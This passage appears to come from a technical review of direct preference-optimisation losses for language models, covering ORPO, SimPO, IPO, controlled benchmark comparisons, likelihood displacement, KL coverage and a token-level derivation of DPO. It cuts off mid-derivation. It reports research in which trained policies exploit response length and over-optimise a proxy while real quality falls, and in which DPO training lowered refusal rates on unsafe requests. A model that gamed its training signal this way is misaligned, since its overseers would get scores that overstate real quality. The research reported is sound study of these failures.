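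*KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than those of preference-based methods, despite using simpler labels. It is cautious about any general ranking of losses, arguing that the best one depends on which assumptions suit the setting.

### ORPO and SimPO: no reference model

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of good answers but contains no signal against bad ones. A rejected answer often resembles the chosen one in topic and style, so imitation can make both more likely. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) adds the missing contrast to the fine-tuning loss:

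$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log \bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \lambda \log \sigma\Big(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{1 - \bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{1 - \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\Big)$$

The bar marks a length-normalised probability, $\bar\pi = \pi^{1/|y|}$, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If this probability is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 0.67. The ratio of the odds is 1.5, and with λ = 1 the second term is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$. ORPO starts training from the base model, and the imitation term raises the probability of the chosen responses, so ORPO needs neither a previously fine-tuned model nor a frozen copy.

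*ORPO* (2024) reports that two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models trained this way outscored larger instruction-following models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a strong baseline model. The two models scored 11.33% and 12.20%. These results show that training in a single phase can work, but they don't separate the effect of the loss from the effects of the base model and the data.

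Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) keeps the separate fine-tuning phase and removes the reference model from the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(p_w - p_l) - \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, the same kind of score that RRHF uses.

DPO's implicit reward measures a response's probability under the policy relative to the reference model, but generation depends only on the policy's probability, so the two can rank a pair of responses differently. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that this mismatch is common in DPO and presents SimPO's score as the remedy. That score is the average log-probability per token, so it can still disagree with the probability of the full response. If a chosen response of 100 tokens has an average log-probability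 of −0.5 and a rejected response of 40 tokens has an average of −0.8, SimPO scores the chosen response higher. But the chosen response's total log-probability is −50 and the rejected response's is −32, so the policy is still far more likely to write the rejected response in full.

*MDPO* (2025) explains that the average also keeps the model from drifting towards longer, lower-quality text. The margin γ sets how far the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected response's. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the scores in the example differ by 0.6, which is less than the margin, and the loss is 0.91. Without the margin, it would be 0.44.

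*SimPO* (2024) reports that its method, which uses no reference model, consistently outperforms earlier ones. However, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* cites a comparison in which ordinary DPO beat two reference-free variants every time. The researchers who ran that comparison argue that a strong reference model still matters.

### Other ways to score a response

Direct losses remove the separate reward model from training, but a person or model still has to compare the responses. In online training with an AI judge, the current policy generates two responses, and a language model chooses the better one based on written instructions. The policy then trains on the new pair with DPO or another direct loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* lists Online AI Feedback as an example. In self-rewarding language models, the policy scores its own responses on a five-point scale.

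An AI judge doesn't have to be trained on the preference data. Its standards come from its earlier training and its instructions, so changing the criterion can be as simple as changing the prompt. It still judges responses as a reward model would, and its mistakes become training labels. When the policy judges its own responses, a bias in one round can grow stronger in the next. The CREAM method tries to limit this by encouraging successive versions of the model to rank responses consistently. AI judgement is also common in offline training. For example, the labels in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, come from AI.

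Another group of methods drops the assumption that every response has a score. Suppose judges always prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A policy that always answers A loses every comparison with C, but a mixed policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. The mixed policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rival can beat it more than half the time.

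Nash-MD searches for such a policy by training the model against itself or a slightly altered copy. A preference model compares two responses and estimates which would win. Nash-MD therefore has no reward model in the strict sense, but it still trains a separate preference model. Self-Play Preference Optimization instead trains the policy in repeated rounds against its previous version. Another method, SPO, generates several responses from the policy and rewards each one by the share of comparisons it wins.

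IPO also uses win probabilities and doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, but it draws competing responses from a fixed distribution $\mu$. If $\mu$ contains A, B and C equally often, each wins half its comparisons on average, so IPO leaves the reference model's probabilities for them unchanged. If the reference model nearly always answers A, the trained policy will too, and it will keep losing to C. IPO-MD instead draws competing responses from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, so training becomes a search for an equilibrium.

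On some tasks, a program can score the responses, for example by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running tests on code. Reinforcement learning can use the score as the reward, typically 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. This requires neither a reward model nor preference labels, but it is not a direct method in the sense used here. If the policy writes eight answers and two are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The simplest update subtracts this average from each reward, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and each incorrect one gets −0.25. This update needs no value model, and neither do the reinforcement learning algorithms RLOO and GRPO.

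Direct methods can use a checker too. Iterative RPO and DPO-ST pair correct answers with incorrect ones and train on the pairs. A response can't easily pass a checker without having the property it tests, but that property may be narrow. A correctness checker can't rank two correct explanations by clarity, and if it checks only the final answer, it rewards a faulty derivation that happens to end with the right number.

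### The methods under equal tuning

The papers that introduced these losses used different models, data and amounts of tuning, which makes their results hard to compare. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested eight direct methods with the same procedure. There is a 2025 workshop paper and an extended version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. In the main comparison, every method starts from a fine-tuned model and has a parameter β that scales its score. The team generally tried at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each.

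DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO represent the pairwise losses. The pointwise group consists of APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT. ASFT uses the same odds as ORPO but has separate terms for raising the odds of the chosen response and lowering those of the rejected one. Cal-DPO fits the pointwise group less well because its loss combines a pairwise term with separate targets for the two responses. KTO is not included, but with equal weights and $z_0$ fixed at zero, its loss on a pair is the same as APO-Zero's up to a constant.

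Separating fine-tuning from preference training helped ORPO most. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1% for ORPO and from 14.5% to 16.4% for ASFT, compared with 23.4% for DPO. This metric corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Adding the imitation term back to the loss after separate fine-tuning lowered the win rate to 13.4% for ORPO and 11.4% for ASFT. Gorbatovski and colleagues had suspected that the term was redundant because the preference terms of both losses already raise the probability of the chosen response.

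In a set-up with more fine-tuning data, tuning β raised AlpacaEval 2 scores by a further 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. In the ICML version, these figures compare tuned β with β = 1 on models that had already had separate fine-tuning. According to the abstract of the 2025 workshop version, the same gains came from the fine-tuning phase and β together, and the changes let both methods match DPO. The later results support the claim about matching DPO for ORPO but not for ASFT.

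The central finding, that pairwise losses tend to beat pointwise ones, survives in the later version with more evidence and a narrower scope:

| Method | Loss | Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | ArenaHard, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | none | 35.6 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
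| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The first two results columns show win rates in per cent, as judged by an AI. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts. The mathematics columns show the average percentage of correct answers over six benchmarks, a measure that requires no judge.

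On summaries, almost every method scores above 90%, and the type of loss makes no clear difference. On ArenaHard, all four pairwise methods score above all four pointwise ones, although the margins of error for DPO and APO-Zero, about two points, overlap. All the pairwise methods also score higher with Mistral 7B and with the 14B mathematics model, but with the 14B model the lowest pairwise score is only half a point above the highest pointwise one. With the 7B mathematics model, the two groups' scores overlap.

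A complete separation is the strongest result this design can produce. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so a random split has a 1 in 70 chance of producing one. This equals the p-value of 0.014 that the team reports for the 8B model.

The cleanest tests keep the score fixed and change only the form of the loss. ORPO, which is pairwise, and ASFT, which is pointwise, both use the odds score, and ORPO scores 7.4 points higher on ArenaHard. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested two other scores with both forms of loss on the 14B mathematics model. With the AlphaPO score, the pairwise loss reached 31.6% and the pointwise loss 29.2%. With a score based on forward KL, the pairwise loss reached 28.4% and the pointwise loss 27.5%.

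The choice of score is secondary when choosing between DPO's probability ratio and ORPO's odds, but these extra tests also show that this doesn't hold for every score. The pairwise loss with the forward-KL score falls 4.4 points below DPO, a larger difference than the one between the two forms of loss, and does worse than every pointwise method in the table.

The proposed explanation is that a pointwise loss uses some of the model's limited capacity to shift the general level of scores for a prompt, which a pairwise loss ignores. This happens because a pointwise loss keeps pushing a chosen response up and a rejected one down even if their order is already right. On an easy task, the model has spare capacity, and on a very hard one, neither loss makes much progress on the difficult pairs, so the gap between the losses should appear at intermediate difficulty. The team supports this with a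 toy network and an analysis of real data, and leaves a formal account to future work.

With initial fine-tuning on 5–10% of about 208,000 example dialogues, the methods reached at least 95% of the score they achieved with the full set. With 1–5% of the dialogues, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods, so a reference model may help most when the starting model has had little fine-tuning.

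*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* tested an overlapping set of methods on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which measures reasoning, knowledge and the ability to follow precise instructions. The figures are averages over six benchmarks:

| Method | Mistral 7B Base | Llama 3 8B Base | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.4 | 31.9 | 34.9 | 38.6 |
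| SLiC-HF | 27.5 | 35.1 | 33.6 | 37.4 |
| RRHF | 25.2 | 31.7 | 33.3 | 38.7 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.4 | 34.0 | 38.2 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.8 | 34.0 | 37.3 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 34.5 | 32.6 | 37.3 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 37.8 |

According to the accompanying text, ORPO is the best method on both base models, but SLiC-HF has the highest average on Llama. KTO, which uses a pointwise loss, beats DPO on both base models, contrary to the pattern in the controlled comparison. But the two sets of tests measure different things, and only Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned all their methods within a common search. On the instruction-tuned models, most methods lowered the average, and the only gain in the table is 0.1 points.

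The methods' ranking also depends on the starting model. RRHF ranks last of the seven on both base models but first on the instruction-tuned Llama model. ORPO ranks first on the Mistral base model but last on the instruction-tuned Mistral model. More than half of its 4.8-point lead over DPO on the base model comes from IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

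## What does a response-level loss constrain, and what does it leave free?

DPO's loss for a preference pair depends on one number: the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. The pair worked through earlier had log-ratios of +2 and −3, a difference of 5. Shifting both log-ratios by the same amount changes neither the loss nor the strength of the training signal:

| Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Chosen response, compared with the reference model | Rejected response, compared with the reference model | Loss (β = 0.1) |
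|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 7 times more likely | 20 times less likely | 0.47 |
| −5 | −10 | 150 times less likely | 22,000 times less likely | 0.47 |
| +10 | +5 | 22,000 times more likely | 150 times more likely | 0.47 |

The second policy has become much less likely to generate the answer the judges preferred. The third has become much more likely to generate the one they rejected, which is a failure if the aim was to suppress it.

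Each log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so the loss also leaves open how much each token contributes. A log-ratio of +2 can come from twenty tokens that gain 0.1 each, or from one token that gains 12 and ten that lose 1 each. The loss has no term for responses outside the pair. IPO's finite target limits how far the two log-ratios move apart, and SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token, but neither loss changes if both log-ratios (for IPO) or both averages (for SimPO) shift by the same amount.

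### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to 1, so any probability the chosen response loses goes to other responses. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response 60%, the rejected one 30%, and a third response, which appears in no pair, 10%. A policy that gives them 99%, 0.3% and 0.7% has a loss of about 0.47, and so does one that gives them 0.4%, almost nothing and 99.6%. Whether the second policy is acceptable depends on how good the third response is.

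*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for training that lowers the loss while lowering the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The paper calls this displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment uses prompts that contain a statement, to which the model replies with a single token saying whether it agrees. The team fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on just one prompt. Each row below averages ten runs with different prompts and gives the largest fall during training:

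| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In the third row, the probability went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless. In the other rows, some of it went to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Earlier explanations for the effect were limited model capacity, long responses, large numbers of training pairs or the initial fine-tuning. The effect occurred with a single prompt and one-token answers, so neither long responses nor many training pairs are necessary for it. It also appeared in models without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO.

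Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the way a language model scores tokens. The model represents the text so far as a vector and scores each possible next token by comparing that vector with the token's own. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the text's vector in the direction of No's vector minus Never's. Every token's score then rises or falls depending on how closely its vector aligns with that direction. In a one-dimensional illustration with fixed token vectors, let Yes have the value 1, No −1 and Never −1.5. The difference between No and Never is +0.5, and moving the text's vector by that amount changes the three scores by +0.5, −0.5 and −0.75. No's score has increased relative to Never's, as the loss requires, but only Yes's score has risen. Real models use thousands of dimensions, and training changes the token vectors too, but the same thing can happen whenever a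 preference pair contains two similar answers.

For longer responses, the team derived a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over all positions of the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two long vectors point the same way. To test it, the team sorted the preference dataset UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs. The ordering was exactly as predicted: the higher the scores in a subset, the more the chosen responses lost, and in the subsets with low scores they gained. Neither the number of edits that separate the two texts nor the similarity of their final internal vectors predicted displacement.

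This can make models less safe, as an experiment with unsafe requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench showed. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every request. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, when it should have risen. Held-out prompts showed similar drops. In more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another, much as it had with No and Never.

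The proposed remedy is to filter the data. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an imitation term for the chosen response to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more lowered refusal rates again. Discarding at least 85% of the pairs is a drawback when data are scarce. Pairs with one clear refusal and one clear non-refusal tended to score low, so collecting more pairs like these could achieve the same thing without such heavy filtering.

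Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction-following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often benign there. A request for advice has many good answers, so probability that leaves one can easily move to another, but this is less likely for a mathematics problem, which has few. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this connection when reviewing earlier findings that DPO tends to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning.

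### Why the two probabilities move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain the joint movement through the gradients. Let $g_w$ be the direction in parameter space that raises the chosen response's log-probability fastest, and $g_l$ the same for the rejected response. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities therefore change by approximately

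$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive and combines the step size, β and the pair's current weight. The inner product appears in both expressions, and this coupling is what Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The gap between the log-probabilities never shrinks under this approximation, but each of them can go either way. Some invented values show the possibilities:

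| $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ | Inner product | Change in chosen (units of $C$) | Change in rejected (units of $C$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, as in the second row, where both probabilities fall.

Shared wording makes the inner product large. In a test with GPT-2 small, the chosen response named the correct sentiment of a short message and the rejected one named the opposite. When the responses were "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen one became more likely. When both responses continued with the same words, as in "Positive sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen one became less likely, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions,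 while those for the identical words pointed in nearly the same direction. A simplified model in the paper gives the same pattern, in which the contrasting token in the chosen response gains probability and the shared tokens after it lose some.

The apparent conflict with Razin and colleagues, who found displacement even with single tokens, comes from different assumptions. Yuan and colleagues' proof for single tokens freezes the vector that represents the text, trains only the last layer, and assumes that the model starts out undecided among a set of tokens. In Razin and colleagues' analysis, the text's vector also moves, and that movement raises the probability of Yes when the model is trained to prefer No over Never. The two papers also differ over surface similarity, since Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits between two responses didn't predict displacement on UltraFeedback.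 Gradients can overlap because responses share words, but they can also overlap when the wording differs.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, with $h_w$ and $h_l$ as the two log-ratios, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(h_w - h_l) - \lambda \max(0, -h_w)\big)$$

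For the pair at +2 and −3, the penalty is zero and the loss stays at 0.47. For the pair at −5 and −10, with λ = 0.5, the penalty is 2.5 and the loss rises from the same 0.47 to 2.13. The gradient update for the second pair now pushes the chosen response's log-probability up with a coefficient of β + λ = 0.6, compared with 0.1 for pushing the rejected response's down.

When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell under DPO but rose steadily under DPO-Positive and under losses with an imitation term, such as RRHF and SLiC-HF. With the gradients in the second row of the table, however, DPO-Positive's stronger push on the chosen response raises the log-probability of the rejected one too, because the two still overlap. DPO-Positive also does not constrain responses outside the pair.

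Researchers were still working on displacement in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and cites eleven papers on it. *ACPO* (2026) found the same pattern in models that process images and text. Under standard DPO, the chosen response's implicit reward rose briefly, then declined markedly after step 1,000. ACPO constrains the two responses asymmetrically so that most of the change falls on the rejected one.

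With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traced a significant part of the fall in the likelihood of chosen responses to a few outlier tokens whose probability dropped sharply. A regularisation term aimed at such tokens kept that likelihood roughly constant throughout DPO training. This suggests that the drop in a response's total log-probability can overstate how much of the response has become less likely under the policy.

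### When a falling likelihood is expected

Some decline follows from the mathematics. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, consider the average implicit reward of responses that the reference model writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

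The right-hand side is minus β times the forward KL divergence. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both sides are zero. Once they differ, the divergence is positive and the average implicit reward is negative.

DPO users often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Assuming the reference model then writes responses like these, the chosen responses' average implicit reward must also fall. In tests with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell during DPO when the model had first been fine-tuned this way. Without that fine-tuning, the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero and the average showed little trend.

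Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) dispute that assumption in *The Importance of Online Data*. They consider it more realistic that the reference model generates both responses in a pair, so the identity applies to the average over both. The fall in the average log-ratio can then come entirely from the rejected responses. For example, if the reference model gives two answers 50% each and the policy gives the chosen one 99%, the log-ratio is +0.68 for the chosen answer and −3.91 for the rejected one. The average is −1.61, as the identity requires, even though the chosen answer has become more likely.

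Given this identity, a decline in the probability of the chosen responses doesn't prove that training went wrong. The decline may still be harmful, because the identity holds for every policy that differs from the reference model, including one that writes nonsense. The identity also doesn't limit how far the probability falls or determine which responses become more likely.

Experiments support this mixed reading. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared the likelihood of the chosen responses with the quality of the policy's summaries, as judged by GPT-4. As the likelihood fell, quality first rose and then, past a certain point, dropped.

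Song and colleagues show how a decline in the log-probability of preferred responses can help. In a synthetic task with 100 possible responses, 16 numerical features determined each response's reward. The preference pairs covered only the first 50 responses, which did not include the best one. DPO lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses but raised that of the best response, because what the policy learned about the features also applied to responses it had never seen. Online reinforcement learning with a reward model did the same. In a second task, with 500 responses that shared no features, DPO again moved probability to responses outside the data, but it had learned nothing that could distinguish the good ones from the bad. A language model falls between these cases, since its knowledge carries over to new responses but not always correctly.

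### Why the KL limit fails outside the data

Classical RLHF applies its KL penalty to responses sampled from the current policy, including ones unlike any in the dataset. DPO's loss contains log-ratios only for responses in the dataset, so the policy can move far from the reference model on other responses without changing the loss.

Suppose the reference model gives two answers a probability of about 50% each and a third answer a probability of one in a million. The data contain only the first two, and judges like them equally. Staying with the reference model minimises the loss. A policy that gives the first two answers 25% each and the third 50% has exactly the same loss, because the log-ratios of the first two answers both fall by 0.69. This policy's reverse KL divergence from the reference model is about 6.2, so with β = 0.1 the penalty in the classical objective would be 0.62. If the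 reference model gave the third answer zero probability, the divergence would be infinite.

Song and colleagues turn this into a general result about coverage, or how well the data distribution includes the responses a policy might produce. Global coverage requires a limit on the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every response. They prove that without it, a policy can fit the preferences almost perfectly on the data and still do arbitrarily badly on the KL-regularised objective. This also holds for IPO. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to this limit times the root-mean-square error in the implicit reward.

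Classical RLHF needs only local coverage, a limit on the ratio of the policy's response probabilities to the reference model's for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. The KL penalty keeps the trained policy in that region. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$ and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the trained policy's divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$.

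A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the divergence is infinite only in theory. In practice, the limit in the global condition becomes extremely large. The comparison also relies on bounded reward scores. A reward model that gave an unseen response an unlimited score would mislead RLHF in the same way. Song and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that RLHF implementations usually clip or normalise scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound.

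Their proposed method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the stored pairs and adds a reverse-KL penalty on new responses from the policy. These need no labels and no reward model. On Reddit summaries, with averages over three runs, HyPO stayed closer to the reference model and also wrote better summaries:

| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | Reverse KL from the reference model |
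|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rate was still below published results for PPO, so the missing KL penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gap between DPO and classical RLHF. HyPO also has to generate text during training, which DPO avoids. Some token-level methods instead add a KL term at each position of the stored responses.

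Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by analysing the loss. A dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses, so many different policies can minimise the loss, and they give conditions under which infinitely many of these policies put probability on responses outside the data. When they trained a small network on one preference between two sequences of actions, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

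### Longer answers and over-optimisation

A policy can easily exploit length, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, a 100-token response gains 1 and a 500-token response gains 5. When judges tend to choose longer answers, this small, general shift raises the chosen response's log-ratio more than the rejected one's in many pairs, without improving the content of any answer.

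According to Rafailov and colleagues' scaling study, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), by Park and colleagues, found that DPO-trained models wrote longer and longer responses during training, while their win rate stopped improving after a certain point. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changed how DPO computes a response's likelihood to reduce DPO's sensitivity to length. It reported better performance with responses 10–40% shorter, which suggests that much of the extra text added nothing.

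The scaling study examined whether length was the whole problem. It started from over-optimisation in classical RLHF, where a policy's reward-model score keeps rising while its real quality stagnates or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had measured this by using one fixed reward model in place of human judges and training a second, imperfect one on its labels. A direct method has no separate reward model to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid over-optimisation.

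Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. With a weak KL constraint, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once. IPO deteriorated less than the other losses, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline, which fits the argument for a finite target.

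The win rates followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the data. If $a$ is twice $b$, for example, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and returns to its starting level at about 55. This formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

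Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, but it didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Length also predicted the implicit reward better in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity relies more on simple features.

These results are from 2024 and come from small models, so the turning points won't carry over directly to current systems. Additional runs on Gemma 2 2B and a dialogue dataset showed similar trends. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs was clearly related to the win rate. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lowest DPO loss may therefore pick one whose answers have already become worse.

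## Does response-level training already score individual tokens?

DPO learns from labels on whole responses, but its implicit reward is a sum of scores for single tokens:

$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The split is possible with any two language models, so it doesn't by itself give these numbers a meaning. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss a second time, starting from rewards for single tokens, and interpret each score as an estimate of how much the token improved the prospects of the response.

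### Writing as a series of decisions

The derivation treats writing as a token-level decision process. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far. Choosing the next token $a_t$ leads to the state $s_{t+1}$ and earns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, which may be zero for every token but the last. It assumes that judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each response scored by the sum of its token rewards.

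The value $V^*(s)$ of a partial response $s$ is the reward still to come if the best policy writes the rest, minus the KL penalty incurred along the way. The Q-function $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward for choosing $a$ as the next token plus the value of the resulting text. The advantage is the difference $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is positive when the token is better than the state's value would suggest. The asterisk denotes the best policy, whereas PPO's value model estimates similar quantities for the current policy.

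At each position, the best policy has the same form as in the response-level derivation, with one token in place of a whole response:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms shows that β times the token's log-ratio equals its advantage. (Rafailov and colleagues include the term $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the Q-function, which lets them describe the language model's raw token scores as a Q-function. Keeping the term separate leads to the same policy and the same loss.)

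For example, suppose a prompt asks for a French greeting. The reference model starts with "Bon" or "Good" and continues with "jour" or "day", each with probability 0.5. "Bonjour" earns a reward of 2 at its last token, and every other combination earns nothing. With β = 1, the values work out as follows:

| Token | Reward | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Probability, reference → best policy |
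|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bon" | 0 | 0.95 | 1.43 | +0.48 | 0.50 → 0.81 |
| "Good" | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | 0.50 → 0.19 |
| "jour" after "Bon" | 2 | 1.43 | 0 | +0.57 | 0.50 → 0.88 |
| "day" after "Bon" | 0 | 1.43 | 0 | −1.43 | 0.50 → 0.12 |

"Bon" receives no reward itself, but it has a positive advantage because it makes "Bonjour" possible. This is credit assignment, which gives an earlier token part of the final reward it helped produce.

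### From token rewards back to the DPO loss

The Bellman equation links a token's Q-value to what follows:

$$Q^*(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

The value after the last token is zero. Subtracting $V^*(s_t)$ from both sides turns the left-hand side into the advantage, which equals β times the log-ratio:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

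Adding these equations over all $T$ tokens makes the sum telescope. Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the value at the start remains:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

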